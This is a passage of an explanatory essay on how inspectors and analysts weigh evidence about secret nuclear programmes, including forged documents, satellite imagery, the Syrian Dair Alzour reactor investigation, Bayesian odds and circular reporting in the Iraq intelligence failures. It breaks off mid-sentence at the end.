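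Comparisons with published work were no more decisive. Albright thought the curve resembled one in a 1972 paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress plotted both on the same time axis and found that the leaked curve took about 130 nanoseconds to peak, whereas a realistic one takes 30 to 40. Common Dreams reported a closer match with a curve in a 2009 journal article by the retired Swiss engineer Walter Seifritz, which showed about 18 kilotons released over 0.1 microseconds. Butt suggested that somebody might have crudely scaled that curve up to 50 kilotons. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also suspected that the graph's makers had copied from published work. But the article was available to Iranian scientists as well as forgers, so the resemblance does little to show which of them made the graph.

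The IAEA reportedly had a spreadsheet with data that gave the same 50-kiloton yield as the graph. Butt pointed out that somebody could have made it by typing in points from the graph, and Kemp agreed that one made that way would mean nothing. The spreadsheet would count as separate evidence if it had reached the agency by another route, or if it contained calculations that nobody could reconstruct from the graph.

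Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy scholar, believed Iran had run a secret weapons programme until 2003, but he was sceptical of the graph. He wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012) that he expected such documents to exist but was not convinced that this was one of them. The IAEA (2015) later concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. This does not settle whether the graph is genuine, because somebody could have forged it even if Iran did that work.

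Butt and Dalnoki-Veress wanted the IAEA to exclude evidence from its reports if there was the slightest doubt about its authenticity. Few intelligence documents would meet that standard, so the rule makes more sense if it applies only to formal findings.

### Why passing the tests proves little

A careful forger can use the same calendars, statute books and lists of ministers as the verifier, so passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose that genuine letters pass only 95 times in 100, because real clerks sometimes make mistakes, while careless forgeries pass 10 times and careful ones 90. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. If all three kinds of letter were equally likely at the start, a letter that fails is 18 times as likely to be a careless forgery as to be genuine. A letter that passes is hardly more likely to be genuine than to be a careful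 forgery.

The strength of the evidence from authenticity tests depends on who might have forged the document. If the suspect is a freelance seller, passing every test is reasonably good evidence that it is genuine, but the evidence is much weaker if the suspect is an intelligence service with linguists, engineers and a collection of genuine letters to copy.

Publishing the results of a test helps the next forger, who learns which mistakes to avoid. A verifier therefore has a reason to keep some checks secret, such as whether a letter's number fits the issuing office's numbering system. Other governments cannot repeat a secret check, so they have to take the verifier's word for the result.

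A detailed match between a document and published material can have two explanations. The IAEA noted in its 2015 assessment that some text and parameters in the intelligence about Iran's modelling matched papers that Iranian scientists had published. Scientists often reuse their own sentences and figures, so a genuine document could contain such matches. A forger could also have copied the passages to make the file look like those scientists' work.

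### Why one genuine page does not authenticate a file

The easiest way to make a convincing false file may be to start with a real one. If a bundle contains forty routine letters that a spy actually copied, a forger needs to add only one page, and the forty letters will pass every test. The verifier therefore has to test each page separately and be strictest with the page that carries the accusation. A genuine invoice for laboratory equipment shows that somebody had access to the laboratory's invoices, but it doesn't show that a bomb design in the same folder is genuine.

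True details had the same misleading effect in the Niger case. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican did visit Niger in February 1999. American agencies already had reports from that year about preparations for the trip, and several analysts noticed that the new intelligence matched them. Iraq told the IAEA that the visit might have led to the uranium story. The trip did not show that the ambassador discussed uranium, still less that the two governments signed a contract 17 months later. Someone who knew about the trip could have invented the contract to fit it.

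A forged page can sometimes discredit others in the same file. One of the papers from Rome described a military campaign against the major world powers, coordinated by Niger's embassy in Rome, with Iraq and Iran both taking part. The State Department analyst thought this was ridiculous. Because the paper carried the same embassy stamp as the uranium agreement, he concluded that the agreement was probably a forgery too.

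His reasoning depended on the stamp, which suggested that the same person had made both papers. Without such a link, the absurd page would have been a reason for suspicion but not proof that the others were false. A shared stamp is much weaker evidence that a page is genuine, because a forger can copy a real stamp from one letter onto another.

A verifier should ask for the whole file, even if the supplier offers only the pages that seem relevant. The analyst's first strong reason for doubting the Niger agreement came from a page that did not mention uranium, which a supplier selecting relevant pages would probably have left out.

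## Finding public evidence that bears on the accusation

If a leaked document or secret briefing is accurate, the activity it describes should have left other traces. A hidden plant needs a building, equipment, power and people, and some of these leave signs that an outsider can find. The search works best if the verifier decides beforehand which signs to expect.

### Turning an accusation into predictions

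In April 2008 the United States accused Syria of secretly building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and most others call al-Kibar. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the reactor used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and gas to carry away the heat, like North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. It was meant to make plutonium, could not produce electricity and had not yet received its fuel. Its alleged output was about 25 megawatts of heat.

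An analyst can turn most of that into things to look for. A 25-megawatt reactor has to get rid of 25 megawatts of heat. If river water takes it away and warms by 10 °C on the way through, the flow has to be

25,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 600 kg per second

or about 600 litres every second. If the accusation is true, there should therefore be large pumps on the riverbank, a pipe to the building and another pipe back to the river. The building should be tens of metres wide, with room for thick concrete shielding. There should be no power lines or switching equipment for sending electricity out.

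Verifiers also need to test the accused state's account in the same way. Syria later said that the building had a missile-related purpose and that the pumps served a civilian water plant. A missile building should have openings that a missile can pass through, and it has little use for 600 litres of water a second. If the pumps served a water plant, a pipe should run from them to the plant. The most useful predictions are those on which the two accounts differ. A reactor and a missile store might both be built in a remote canyon, so the site's remoteness does little to distinguish them.

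The order matters because people can easily explain what they have already seen. An analyst who has read about a secret reactor and then sees a large square building can find a reason why almost any feature fits. A written list makes it harder to overlook features that do not fit.

The IAEA's catalogue of signs for this purpose is called the Physical Model. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, describes its three grades of indicator. A strong indicator is necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Cooling is a medium indicator of a reactor of this size. Finding it proves little, since oil-fired power stations need cooling too, but a thorough search that found none would almost rule out such a reactor.

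Verifiers have to search thoroughly because the builder may have hidden the signs they are looking for. American officials said that their overhead pictures of the Syrian building showed no large electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system. The water pipes ran up a canyon to an underground tank. Anyone who took the absence of cooling towers as refuting the accusation would have wrongly cleared the site.

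An analyst therefore also needs to know how often a given search would find a sign that is there. Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018), in *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities*, point out that this rate is usually unknown for undeclared sites, partly because nobody knows how much territory there is to search or what share of it the staff can cover. They expect discoveries of such sites to remain largely a matter of luck. An accusation that names a place makes this problem much smaller by narrowing the area to search.

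### Satellite images

The sharpest commercial satellites that take ordinary photographs have pixels about 30 centimetres wide. The Syrian building, which was 47 metres square, would be about 157 pixels across in their pictures, and a lorry about eight. These satellites photograph mainly what customers ask for, so the archive may hold only a few sharp pictures of places customers rarely requested. Fleets of small satellites, such as the American company Planet's, photograph most of the world's land every day, but with pixels of about three metres. The building would be 16 pixels across and the lorry less than one. Daily pictures are good for dating a change, such as the week a wall went up, but poor for identifying equipment.

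Neither works through cloud or in the dark. Radar satellites send out their own pulses and can work in both conditions, and the best commercial ones now show details smaller than half a metre. But radar images are harder to read than photographs, because they record how surfaces reflect the pulses, which depends on the surfaces' shape, angle and material. Thermal images can show whether a plant is running. The free ones from the American government's Landsat satellites measure heat in squares 100 metres wide, and the Syrian building would have filled less than a quarter of one. Private firms have built thermal sensors with much smaller pixels, but their archives are short. No thermal sensor would have helped at Dair Alzour, because an unfinished reactor gives off no heat.

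The usual way to hide evidence from satellite analysts is to put a roof over it. A state can also place a secret plant inside an existing military base, where fences and guards attract no notice. Renda and colleagues warn that a small enrichment plant, or a crude plant for extracting plutonium, may be very hard to spot, particularly before it starts operating.

Image archives can also show that someone else is interested in a site. When Pabian and colleagues checked one company's catalogue for a site in Iran, they found repeated pictures centred exactly on it from early 2014, so another customer was already interested. A verifier that orders pictures of a suspected site may reveal its own interest in the same way.

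### Trade records, scientific papers and photographs

Trade records can show that a state bought what a hidden programme would need. Governments report imports under product codes that are internationally standard only to six digits, and a single code covers every kind of vacuum pump, from laboratory models to those suited to a centrifuge plant. The published totals do not name the buyers. Shipping records, which commercial firms sell for some countries, often name them, but a careful buyer can split an order among suppliers, go through intermediaries or mix it with ordinary industrial purchases. Public seismic records are mostly useful for accusations about nuclear tests.

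Scientific papers show who has the knowledge for a programme, and occasionally that someone has done more than the state declared. The IAEA found published accounts of Syrian experiments in converting uranium from one chemical form to another, which differed from the experiments Syria had declared at its small research reactor. It raised the papers with Syria in 2010, but needed access and laboratory work to assess Syria's account. Inspectors visited a pilot plant at Homs and took samples, and Syria made the researchers available. In 2011 the agency concluded that Syria's account of this work was "not inconsistent" with its findings.

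A lack of published papers is weaker evidence against an accusation than it seems, because a state can stop its scientists from publishing, and engineers who build plants from well-known designs have little reason to write articles. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, and it may describe a method that nobody has put into practice.

Ground photographs and videos can show the inside of a building, which satellites cannot. The date a picture was posted shows only that it was taken by then, and old pictures often circulate as new ones. Software can now generate convincing photographs of places that do not exist. The best check is to match the picture, feature by feature, with satellite images of the same place. A match shows where the photographer was standing, though a forger can still alter something inside the room.

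Company registers, planning applications and firms' own websites are among the main public signs of large AI data centres. They list owners, dates, floor areas and power connections. But the party under suspicion usually wrote them, and in many countries outsiders cannot see them.

### A copper mill or a uranium mill?

Pabian and colleagues combined most of these sources in a search near Anarak, in central Iran. They started from an October 2014 Iranian news report that the head of the country's atomic energy organisation had visited a nuclear waste store under construction. Early in 2015 they looked for the store on Google Earth and found a likely site with two rings of fencing. Older pictures showed that work there had begun by October 2011. When Iran opened the store in April 2016, official videos confirmed that the analysts had found the right place.

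The same pictures showed a small new ore-processing plant nearby, beside an old mine known to contain copper, nickel, cobalt and uranium. The plant's layout looked much like that of Iran's declared uranium mill at Ardakan. The analysts compared two explanations, that the plant processed copper or uranium, using a method from intelligence work called analysis of competing hypotheses. In this method, the analyst scores every piece of evidence against each explanation instead of collecting support for a favourite.

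The geology favoured copper, because published studies put the uranium in the ore at about 10 parts per million, against roughly 1,000 for a commercial uranium mine. The size of the plant slightly favoured uranium, since copper mills are normally at least two or three times as large as uranium mills. The buildings fitted either explanation. A copper mill of this type needs a hall where an electric current draws the metal out of solution, but the analysts could not confidently identify one. The operating company's website was the deciding evidence for copper. It described a copper mine, gave February 2015 as the date of its first copper, and said that the atomic energy organisation had explored the site and handed it back in 2007.

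The exercise was meant to illustrate the method, not to reach a verdict on the site. Copper and uranium score equally without the website and the other accompanying reports, and a company running a secret uranium mill would presumably also have a website about copper. The analysts accept that the copper explanation's advantage would shrink considerably if the accompanying sources were part of a deception. In favour of copper, they note that a plant in full view of satellites, next to a declared nuclear site, would be a poor choice for secret work. Inspectors could probably settle the question in a day with a few samples.

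### How the IAEA collects and filters public sources

The IAEA set up a centre for collecting and analysing public sources in 1997, when it adopted the Additional Protocol. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), all IAEA staff, describe how the centre worked in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department of Safeguards*. Search filters screened thousands of items a day, and analysts read the hundreds that passed. They sent the most urgent items to the department in a daily newsletter and stored the rest in a searchable database. Staff also compiled more than 100 files a year on individual states, covering subjects from a country's politics to its technical literature, for the yearly evaluation of each state.

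Staff time and language were the main limits. Ordinary search engines covered only a small fraction of the relevant material, so the agency paid for scientific databases and bought software to find pages that search engines had not indexed. It could translate only as many articles as its staff had time for, and was testing machine translation. Software has since made translation far cheaper, but there is also more material, and people still have to judge whether an obscure journal is reliable.

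The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told a meeting at the United Nations in October 2025 that AI tools now help it to filter and order scientific publications, industrial indicators and other public information, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting. He denied that the agency blindly followed the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform", and said that inspectors draw the conclusions.

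His answer deals with the worry that a machine might accuse a state, but a filter can also do harm by leaving things out. Inspectors can check the items the software selects but may never see the ones it discards. The agency could estimate how much the filter misses by having analysts read a random sample of the discarded items and count how many they would have wanted to see.

### Dair Alzour: what the pictures showed in 2007

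Israeli aircraft destroyed the building at Dair Alzour on 6 September 2007. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until March 2018, as the IAEA (2025) notes. Syria at first denied that Israel had hit any target. On 1 October President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the building was "related to the military", according to Arms Control Today's *Clues Emerge Surrounding Airstrike in Syria* (2007). According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, the claim that it was a reactor reached the public mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials.

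In *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, Albright and Brannan (2007) of the Institute for Science and International Security describe a long search for the place in a commercial image of the Euphrates valley taken on 10 August 2007. They found a tall building 47 metres square, about 780 metres from the river, with what looked like a pump station on the bank directly to the west. Its walls were about as long as those of the Yongbyon reactor building, and a faint square on its roof, 24 metres by 22, was the right size for the base of an upper storey like Yongbyon's.

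From the size of the building they estimated a reactor of 20 to 25 megawatts, enough for about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The estimate is easy to reproduce. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day, so

25 megawatts × 300 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 6.8 kilograms

which is a little under the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. It follows only if the building was a reactor, and the analysts did not say that it was. They wrote that construction was not far enough along for a definitive comparison with Yongbyon, and that they did not know whether Syria had a plant for extracting plutonium.

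The analysts' work was only partly independent of the accusation. The press had already reported an official's description of a building like a North Korean reactor, so they knew what kind of building to look for and might have overlooked one of another shape. But the leak could not have affected the picture itself, which was taken four weeks before the strike and showed a pump station. The Washington Post also showed the images to officials and experts familiar with the site, who thought it credible that this was the target. Their view helped confirm the location but added no evidence about what the building was for.

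Ogle Earth (2007), a blog about Google Earth, soon found the same building in free images by following published directions, and called it an "unmistakable candidate nuclear reactor building". The free image was older than the one Albright and Brannan had bought and did not show the pump station. They thought this would make the purpose of the site very difficult to interpret. Their caution was justified, because the older image showed little more than a large square building in a desert.

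A commercial image taken on 24 October showed that the building was gone. The Institute for Science and International Security (2007) reported that Syria had also cut into a nearby hill and apparently used the earth to bury the foundations, which two outside readers had spotted. By 9 January 2008 a new structure was going up on the site (Institute for Science and International Security, *New Construction at Syrian Site*, 2008).

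By then, the public images had established the location, the size of the building, the likely water supply and the hurried burial. The burial was suspicious, but a government might also want to hide the remains of a secret missile building. None of the images showed what had been inside the building.

### What the intelligence added

American agencies had been stuck at the same point until the spring of 2007. In 2001 they had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrian officials, and concluded that these had probably begun by 1997. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the Dair Alzour region. They searched satellite images and found the building, but could not tell what it was. Then they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside the building.

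At the briefing on 24 April 2008, officials explained that they had tied the photographs to the site by comparing the building's windows, doors and wall holes with those in the overhead pictures. In one sequence they followed a ventilation duct from a crawlspace inside the building, out through a window, to the same duct in the satellite image. The interior photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with a pattern of vertical tubes in its top that closely resembled the one at the Yongbyon reactor. Other photographs showed that Syria had added thin walls and a false roof that hid the building's outline.

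The officials also tested other explanations for the site. It had no turbines or fuel store for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes for irrigation or water treatment. When Syria blew up the remains on 10 October 2007, it exposed heavy concrete structures whose positions matched the model analysts had built from the photographs. This was a fairly strong test, because the photographs were taken before the demolition and whoever supplied them could not easily have known what it would expose.

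The officials were less sure about the reactor's purpose. Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cites a Washington Post report that American intelligence had only "low confidence" that the site played a role in a Syrian nuclear programme. The only photograph the officials released of a Syrian and a North Korean official together did not appear to have been taken at the site.

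### The inspectors' visit and Syria's explanations

The IAEA received the American information in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. Its inspectors reached the site on 23 June. The IAEA's Director General later complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) that the use of force and the late information had severely hampered the agency.

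The delay was all the more damaging because no commercial supplier had a high-resolution image of the site taken between the strike and 24 October, 48 days later. The ruin was exposed for a few weeks after the strike, and a sharp photograph from then would have shown the layout of its inner rooms, but by 24 October the site was bare earth. ElBaradei told the Board that this gap was "regrettable and indeed baffling", according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*. The agency had to use images from member states' own satellites, and it asked those states for permission to show them to Syria so that the accused government could see at least part of the evidence.

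Inspectors took samples of soil and dust, and laboratories found a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Natural uranium is the usual fuel for this type of reactor. Syria replied that the accusation concerned an unfinished building with no fuel in it, that one sample contained only three particles, and that four others taken within 30 metres of that one contained none. The first objection was reasonable, because the Americans had said that nobody had loaded fuel into the reactor, so their accusation did not clearly imply that there would be uranium on the ground. But the particles still needed an explanation, and Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles.

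The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) goes through Syria's explanations in detail.

| Syria's explanation | The IAEA's reply |
|---|---|
| The building had a missile-related purpose. | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit missiles, and missile work would not need such large river pumps. |
| The pumps supplied a civilian water-treatment plant about 5 km away. | Before the strike no pipe joined the pumps to the plant. Syria laid one afterwards and removed part of the pipe that had returned water to the river. |
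| The area had too little electricity for a reactor. | Inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running. |
| The uranium came from Israeli missiles. | The shape and distribution of the particles made this improbable. |
| The state's atomic energy body bought barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. | The shipping papers gave acid filtration as the use, and the buyer stopped deliveries after the strike. |
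| The site was military, so Syria owed no further information. | The safeguards agreement has no exception for military sites. |

The pipe is the most damaging of these points because, if Syria's own account were true, inspectors should have found it, and it was not there. The missile explanation for the uranium was weak for another reason. Uranium in munitions is normally depleted, meaning it has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and Arms Control Today quoted a senior UN official as saying that nobody had found a single depleted particle. Israel gave the agency no information about the weapons it had used.

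The barite is more ambiguous, because builders mix it into concrete to stop radiation in hospitals as well as reactors. The contradiction in the papers shows that somebody misdescribed the purchase, but not what the barite was for. The agency concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear use. It was similarly cautious about the samples, because the graphite particles were too small to test for the purity that a reactor needs and the stainless steel had other possible uses.

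### "Very likely" a reactor

On 24 May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In a footnote, the agency explained that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is not possible and that it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information.

The agency's evidence came from three kinds of source, some more independent of the accusers than others. Commercial images from 2001 to 2007 showed the building's dimensions, and satellite images showed that construction began between 26 April and 4 August 2001. The inspectors' own visit supplied the samples and most of what the agency knew about the pumps and electricity. Almost everything about the interior came from governments. Images from two member states, taken just after the strike, showed a large central hall, a cylindrical shield, rooms for heat exchangers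 and a pond for spent fuel. American photographs helped the agency estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

The agency's only independent check on the interior was a radar image taken shortly after the strike, which agreed with the governments' pictures as far as its resolution allowed. Without the intelligence, the agency would still have had evidence of a building of the right size, cooling for a 25-megawatt reactor, unexplained uranium and a false story about a pipe. That would have justified demanding more access, but probably not the words "very likely". Syria had so far not let inspectors visit the three other places that governments had linked to the reactor, and the agency said it could not assess them.

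The IAEA Board accepted the finding in June 2011, declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported the country to the Security Council. In its resolution, the Board noted that evidence had been lost and that Syria had refused to discuss the site in substance since 2008 (IAEA, 2011).

### What inspectors found in 2024–26

The inquiry made progress again in 2024, when inspectors took samples at the three related places and found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of them. Arms Control Today (2025) quotes Grossi as saying that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards fuel. Assad lost power at the end of that year. The new government said it had no information that might explain the particles, SpaceWar reported, but it let inspectors return to the location in June 2025 to take more samples.

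In a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the agency about a site that it had never declared. Israel apparently knew of it already. *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (Axios, 2026) reports that Israeli officials said they had been watching a store for the reactor project's nuclear material for two years, under the name "Site 99". Inspectors confirmed that the newly declared site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods made in Syria, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026). The core of the Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods amounted to roughly one full load. This fits the American statement that Syria had not yet fuelled the reactor.

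Meanwhile, excavators at Dair Alzour dug out what Syria had buried in 2007. Inspectors who went there on 29 August 2026 confirmed that the uncovered cooling system was consistent with that of a reactor, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA also gave its first account of the three related places. One was for converting uranium or making fuel, and the other two had stored construction material. Syria had planned to use one of the stores for reprocessing, or extracting plutonium from used fuel. Albright and Brannan could not say in 2007 whether Syria planned a reprocessing plant, and no satellite image could have shown that.

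The Board closed the file on 9 September. It resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). The agency had established that a reactor and fuel for it existed and that Syria had declared neither.

It did not establish everything the Americans had alleged. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Grossi called the reactor "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". The agency had said in 2011 that its information suggested North Korean help, but Grossi did not pursue the connection and told reporters that nobody had asked him to investigate it further, according to AFP's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

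## Judging how much the public evidence adds

When the IAEA called the Syrian building "very likely" a reactor, it did not publish how much weight it gave each piece of evidence. Probability theory has a simple rule for weighing evidence, which can help verifiers find mistakes in their own reasoning even if they never publish a number.

### The odds calculation

The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, works with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that an accusation is true mean one chance in five, or 20%. Each new finding changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the accusation is true than if it is false:

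odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a government accuses a neighbour of running a secret centrifuge plant at a certain address. Before looking at any evidence about the address, a verifier uses the neighbour's history and resources to put the odds that the plant exists at 1 to 4. It then receives a secret report and judges that such a report is three times as likely if the plant exists as if it does not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

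Next, the verifier buys a commercial image, which shows an unusually heavy power supply and large ventilation units. A real plant would always have these, but so would a quarter of ordinary factories of that size. The ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and the odds become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1. The table shows how the result depends on the second item.

| Second item | Ratio | Final odds | Probability |
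|---|---|---|---|
| Image, if a quarter of ordinary sites look the same | 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Image, if half of ordinary sites look the same | 2 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| A repeat of the secret report | 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The first two rows have the same photograph but differ in how many innocent factories resemble it. The verifier can't learn that number from the photograph, and has to look at a sample of ordinary factories and count how many resemble it.

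Forensic chemists have a similar problem when they compare samples. OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026) separates class characteristics, which every member of a group shares, from individual characteristics, such as trace impurities that vary from batch to batch. Two samples of the same industrial chemical will share class characteristics even if they came from different continents, so that match has a low likelihood ratio. A match on rare impurities has a much higher ratio, though the working group warns that it still does not automatically establish a common origin.

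### When the second item is not new

The verifier can multiply the two items' likelihood ratios only if the items are independent. Otherwise, it has to estimate how much more probable the second item is if the accusation is true than if it is false, given the first item. If the second item is a copy of the first, this ratio is 1, because a copy will match the original whether the original is true or false.

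Circular reporting is the clearest case, as when France's assessment turned out to rest on the same Niger letters as the American one. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), on chemical attacks in Syria, explains that its investigators had to identify circular reporting to ensure that their corroborating sources were independent. They required such sources for every significant element of a finding. Repetition can mislead even without intermediaries. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq found that daily articles on one topic in the President's intelligence briefing gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

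Many reports are only partly independent of each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which tests language models on this problem, gives an example. The starting odds are even, and each original report is right 65% of the time. If two reports from different sources agree, the probability that they are right rises to 78%. If the second is a fresh report from the same source, whose errors partly carry over, the probability rises only to 72%, and if it is a copy, the probability stays at 65%. The source's own reading of the facts is right about 75% of the time, so no number of reports from that source alone can raise the probability above about 75%.

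An analyst who knows the accusation before looking can also make the evidence dependent on it. Suppose an analyst with no prior information would call one in four innocent factories suspicious, but would call half of them suspicious after hearing about secret centrifuges. The ratio for the analyst's opinion then falls from 4 to 2, as in the table. A verifier can reduce the problem by mixing the factory's image with images of ordinary factories and giving them to someone who does not know which factory was accused.

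Selection causes a similar error. If the accuser picked the address because of its ventilation units, finding ventilation units there adds nothing. Searching many places for anything odd is nearly as bad. If each of 50 innocent sites has a 5% chance of showing some strange feature, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

so a verifier who reports only the strange one has found very little.

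American analysts made a version of this mistake in 2002. From March, they saw tanker lorries at ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Iraq had once used lorries of this type to move chemical weapons, and the analysts took their presence as a sign that it had restarted production. According to the WMD Commission, American satellites had begun photographing suspect sites more intensively that month, and had not regularly photographed one of the most important, the Al Musayyib barracks, before then. The satellites would have photographed more lorries even if Iraq had not increased its use of them. Counting lorries per picture at sites with a long photographic record would have been a better test.

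The analysts then reasoned that the lorries carried chemical weapons, that so many lorries meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have made more within the past year. If each step had an 80% chance of being right given the one before, there was only a 51% chance that all three were right. After the war, the imagery agency reassessed the activity at Al Musayyib as ordinary maintenance and supply.

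### What a fruitless search is worth

A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio. If the accusation is false, the search will almost certainly find nothing, so the ratio is roughly the rate at which the search misses real violations. A search that would find a real plant one time in ten has a ratio of 0.9 when it finds nothing. In the example, that lowers the odds after the secret report from 3:4 to 2.7:4, or the probability from 43% to 40%. A search that would find a real plant nine times in ten has a ratio of 0.1 and lowers the probability to 7%.

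The IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The paper applies the same rate to undeclared enrichment, which seems too generous because the detection rate for secret sites is rarely known.

Repeating a poor search helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Ten independent searches, each with a one-in-ten chance of finding the equipment, would together have a ratio of about 0.35 and lower the 43% to 21%. But if a roof covers the equipment, the tenth photograph will miss it for the same reason as the first. The same caution applies to the fruitless searches at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

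A fruitless search should never make an accusation more likely. Before the 2003 war, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the United Nations body that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, showed that Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories were well hidden. The searches did make it more likely that any existing laboratories were well hidden, but they also made it less likely that any existed. The WMD Commission found no sign that the analysts had considered the second effect.

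### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and they later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. In a joint estimate on Iraq in October 2002, most of the agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

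Much of the argument was about whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Even the Energy Department, which doubted the CIA's conclusion, agreed that they could. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the purchase would have been if Iraq had no centrifuge programme, and it would have been quite probable. Iraq made an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, and had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used this alloy for it. The tubes it wanted in 2001 had exactly the same dimensions as those in the rocket, including wall thickness. Iraq would have needed them even if it had no interest in enriching uranium, so the purchase had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

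Some of the technical evidence suggested that the tubes were not meant for centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory, indicated that Iraq's best prototype from before the 1991 war could do four or five times as much enrichment as a machine built from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the latter to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. The Energy Department noted that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run so many.

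The CIA also stressed the tubes' tight tolerances and price. The Energy Department replied that Iraq had used tighter tolerances for its earlier centrifuges, and that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a design. Iraq had offered up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for one without the tight tolerances, so the price did not suggest a special purpose.

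The CIA could easily have checked the rocket explanation. The Nasser 81 was a copy of an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications. The agency declined in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Army analysts dismissed Iraq's own explanation as a "poorly disguised cover story". Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not they were, so its statement was almost no evidence either way, but the analysts counted it in favour of the accusation.

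The joint estimate settled the matter by a vote. Roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority, with the Energy and State Departments dissenting (Institute for Science and International Security, 2003). The count is informative only if the agencies reached their views separately. The WMD Commission found that the CIA became more confident because the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. Those experts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, so their mistake affected more than one agency's judgement.

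The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. It found some evidence that fit this explanation less well, including that Iraq had accepted lower-quality domestic tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. It attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

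### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball", told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed on what he said, and the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. These were worth little more than a handful would have been, because one man's lies could account for all of them.

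The October 2002 estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". There were three others, each of whom had provided a single report. One was another asylum seeker, who withdrew his statement in 2003. The second had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. The Pentagon's intelligence service had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, so analysts began using it again in July. Few details about the third are public.

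Treating such reports as independent can greatly raise the estimated probability that an accusation is true. If the odds began at 1 to 4 and each of the four sources had a ratio of 3, the combined odds would be 81 to 4, a probability of 95%. Curveball's report alone would raise the probability to only 43%. Nobody has shown that the other three copied him, and the CIA found no connection between him and the exile group. But whether exiles want asylum or an invasion, they may share a motive to tell Western governments what those governments expect to hear, and that is enough to make their errors dependent.

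CIA analysts also thought that physical evidence supported him. In December 2002 an aide to the agency's deputy director listed the reasons for believing Curveball, and most of them fail the same test:

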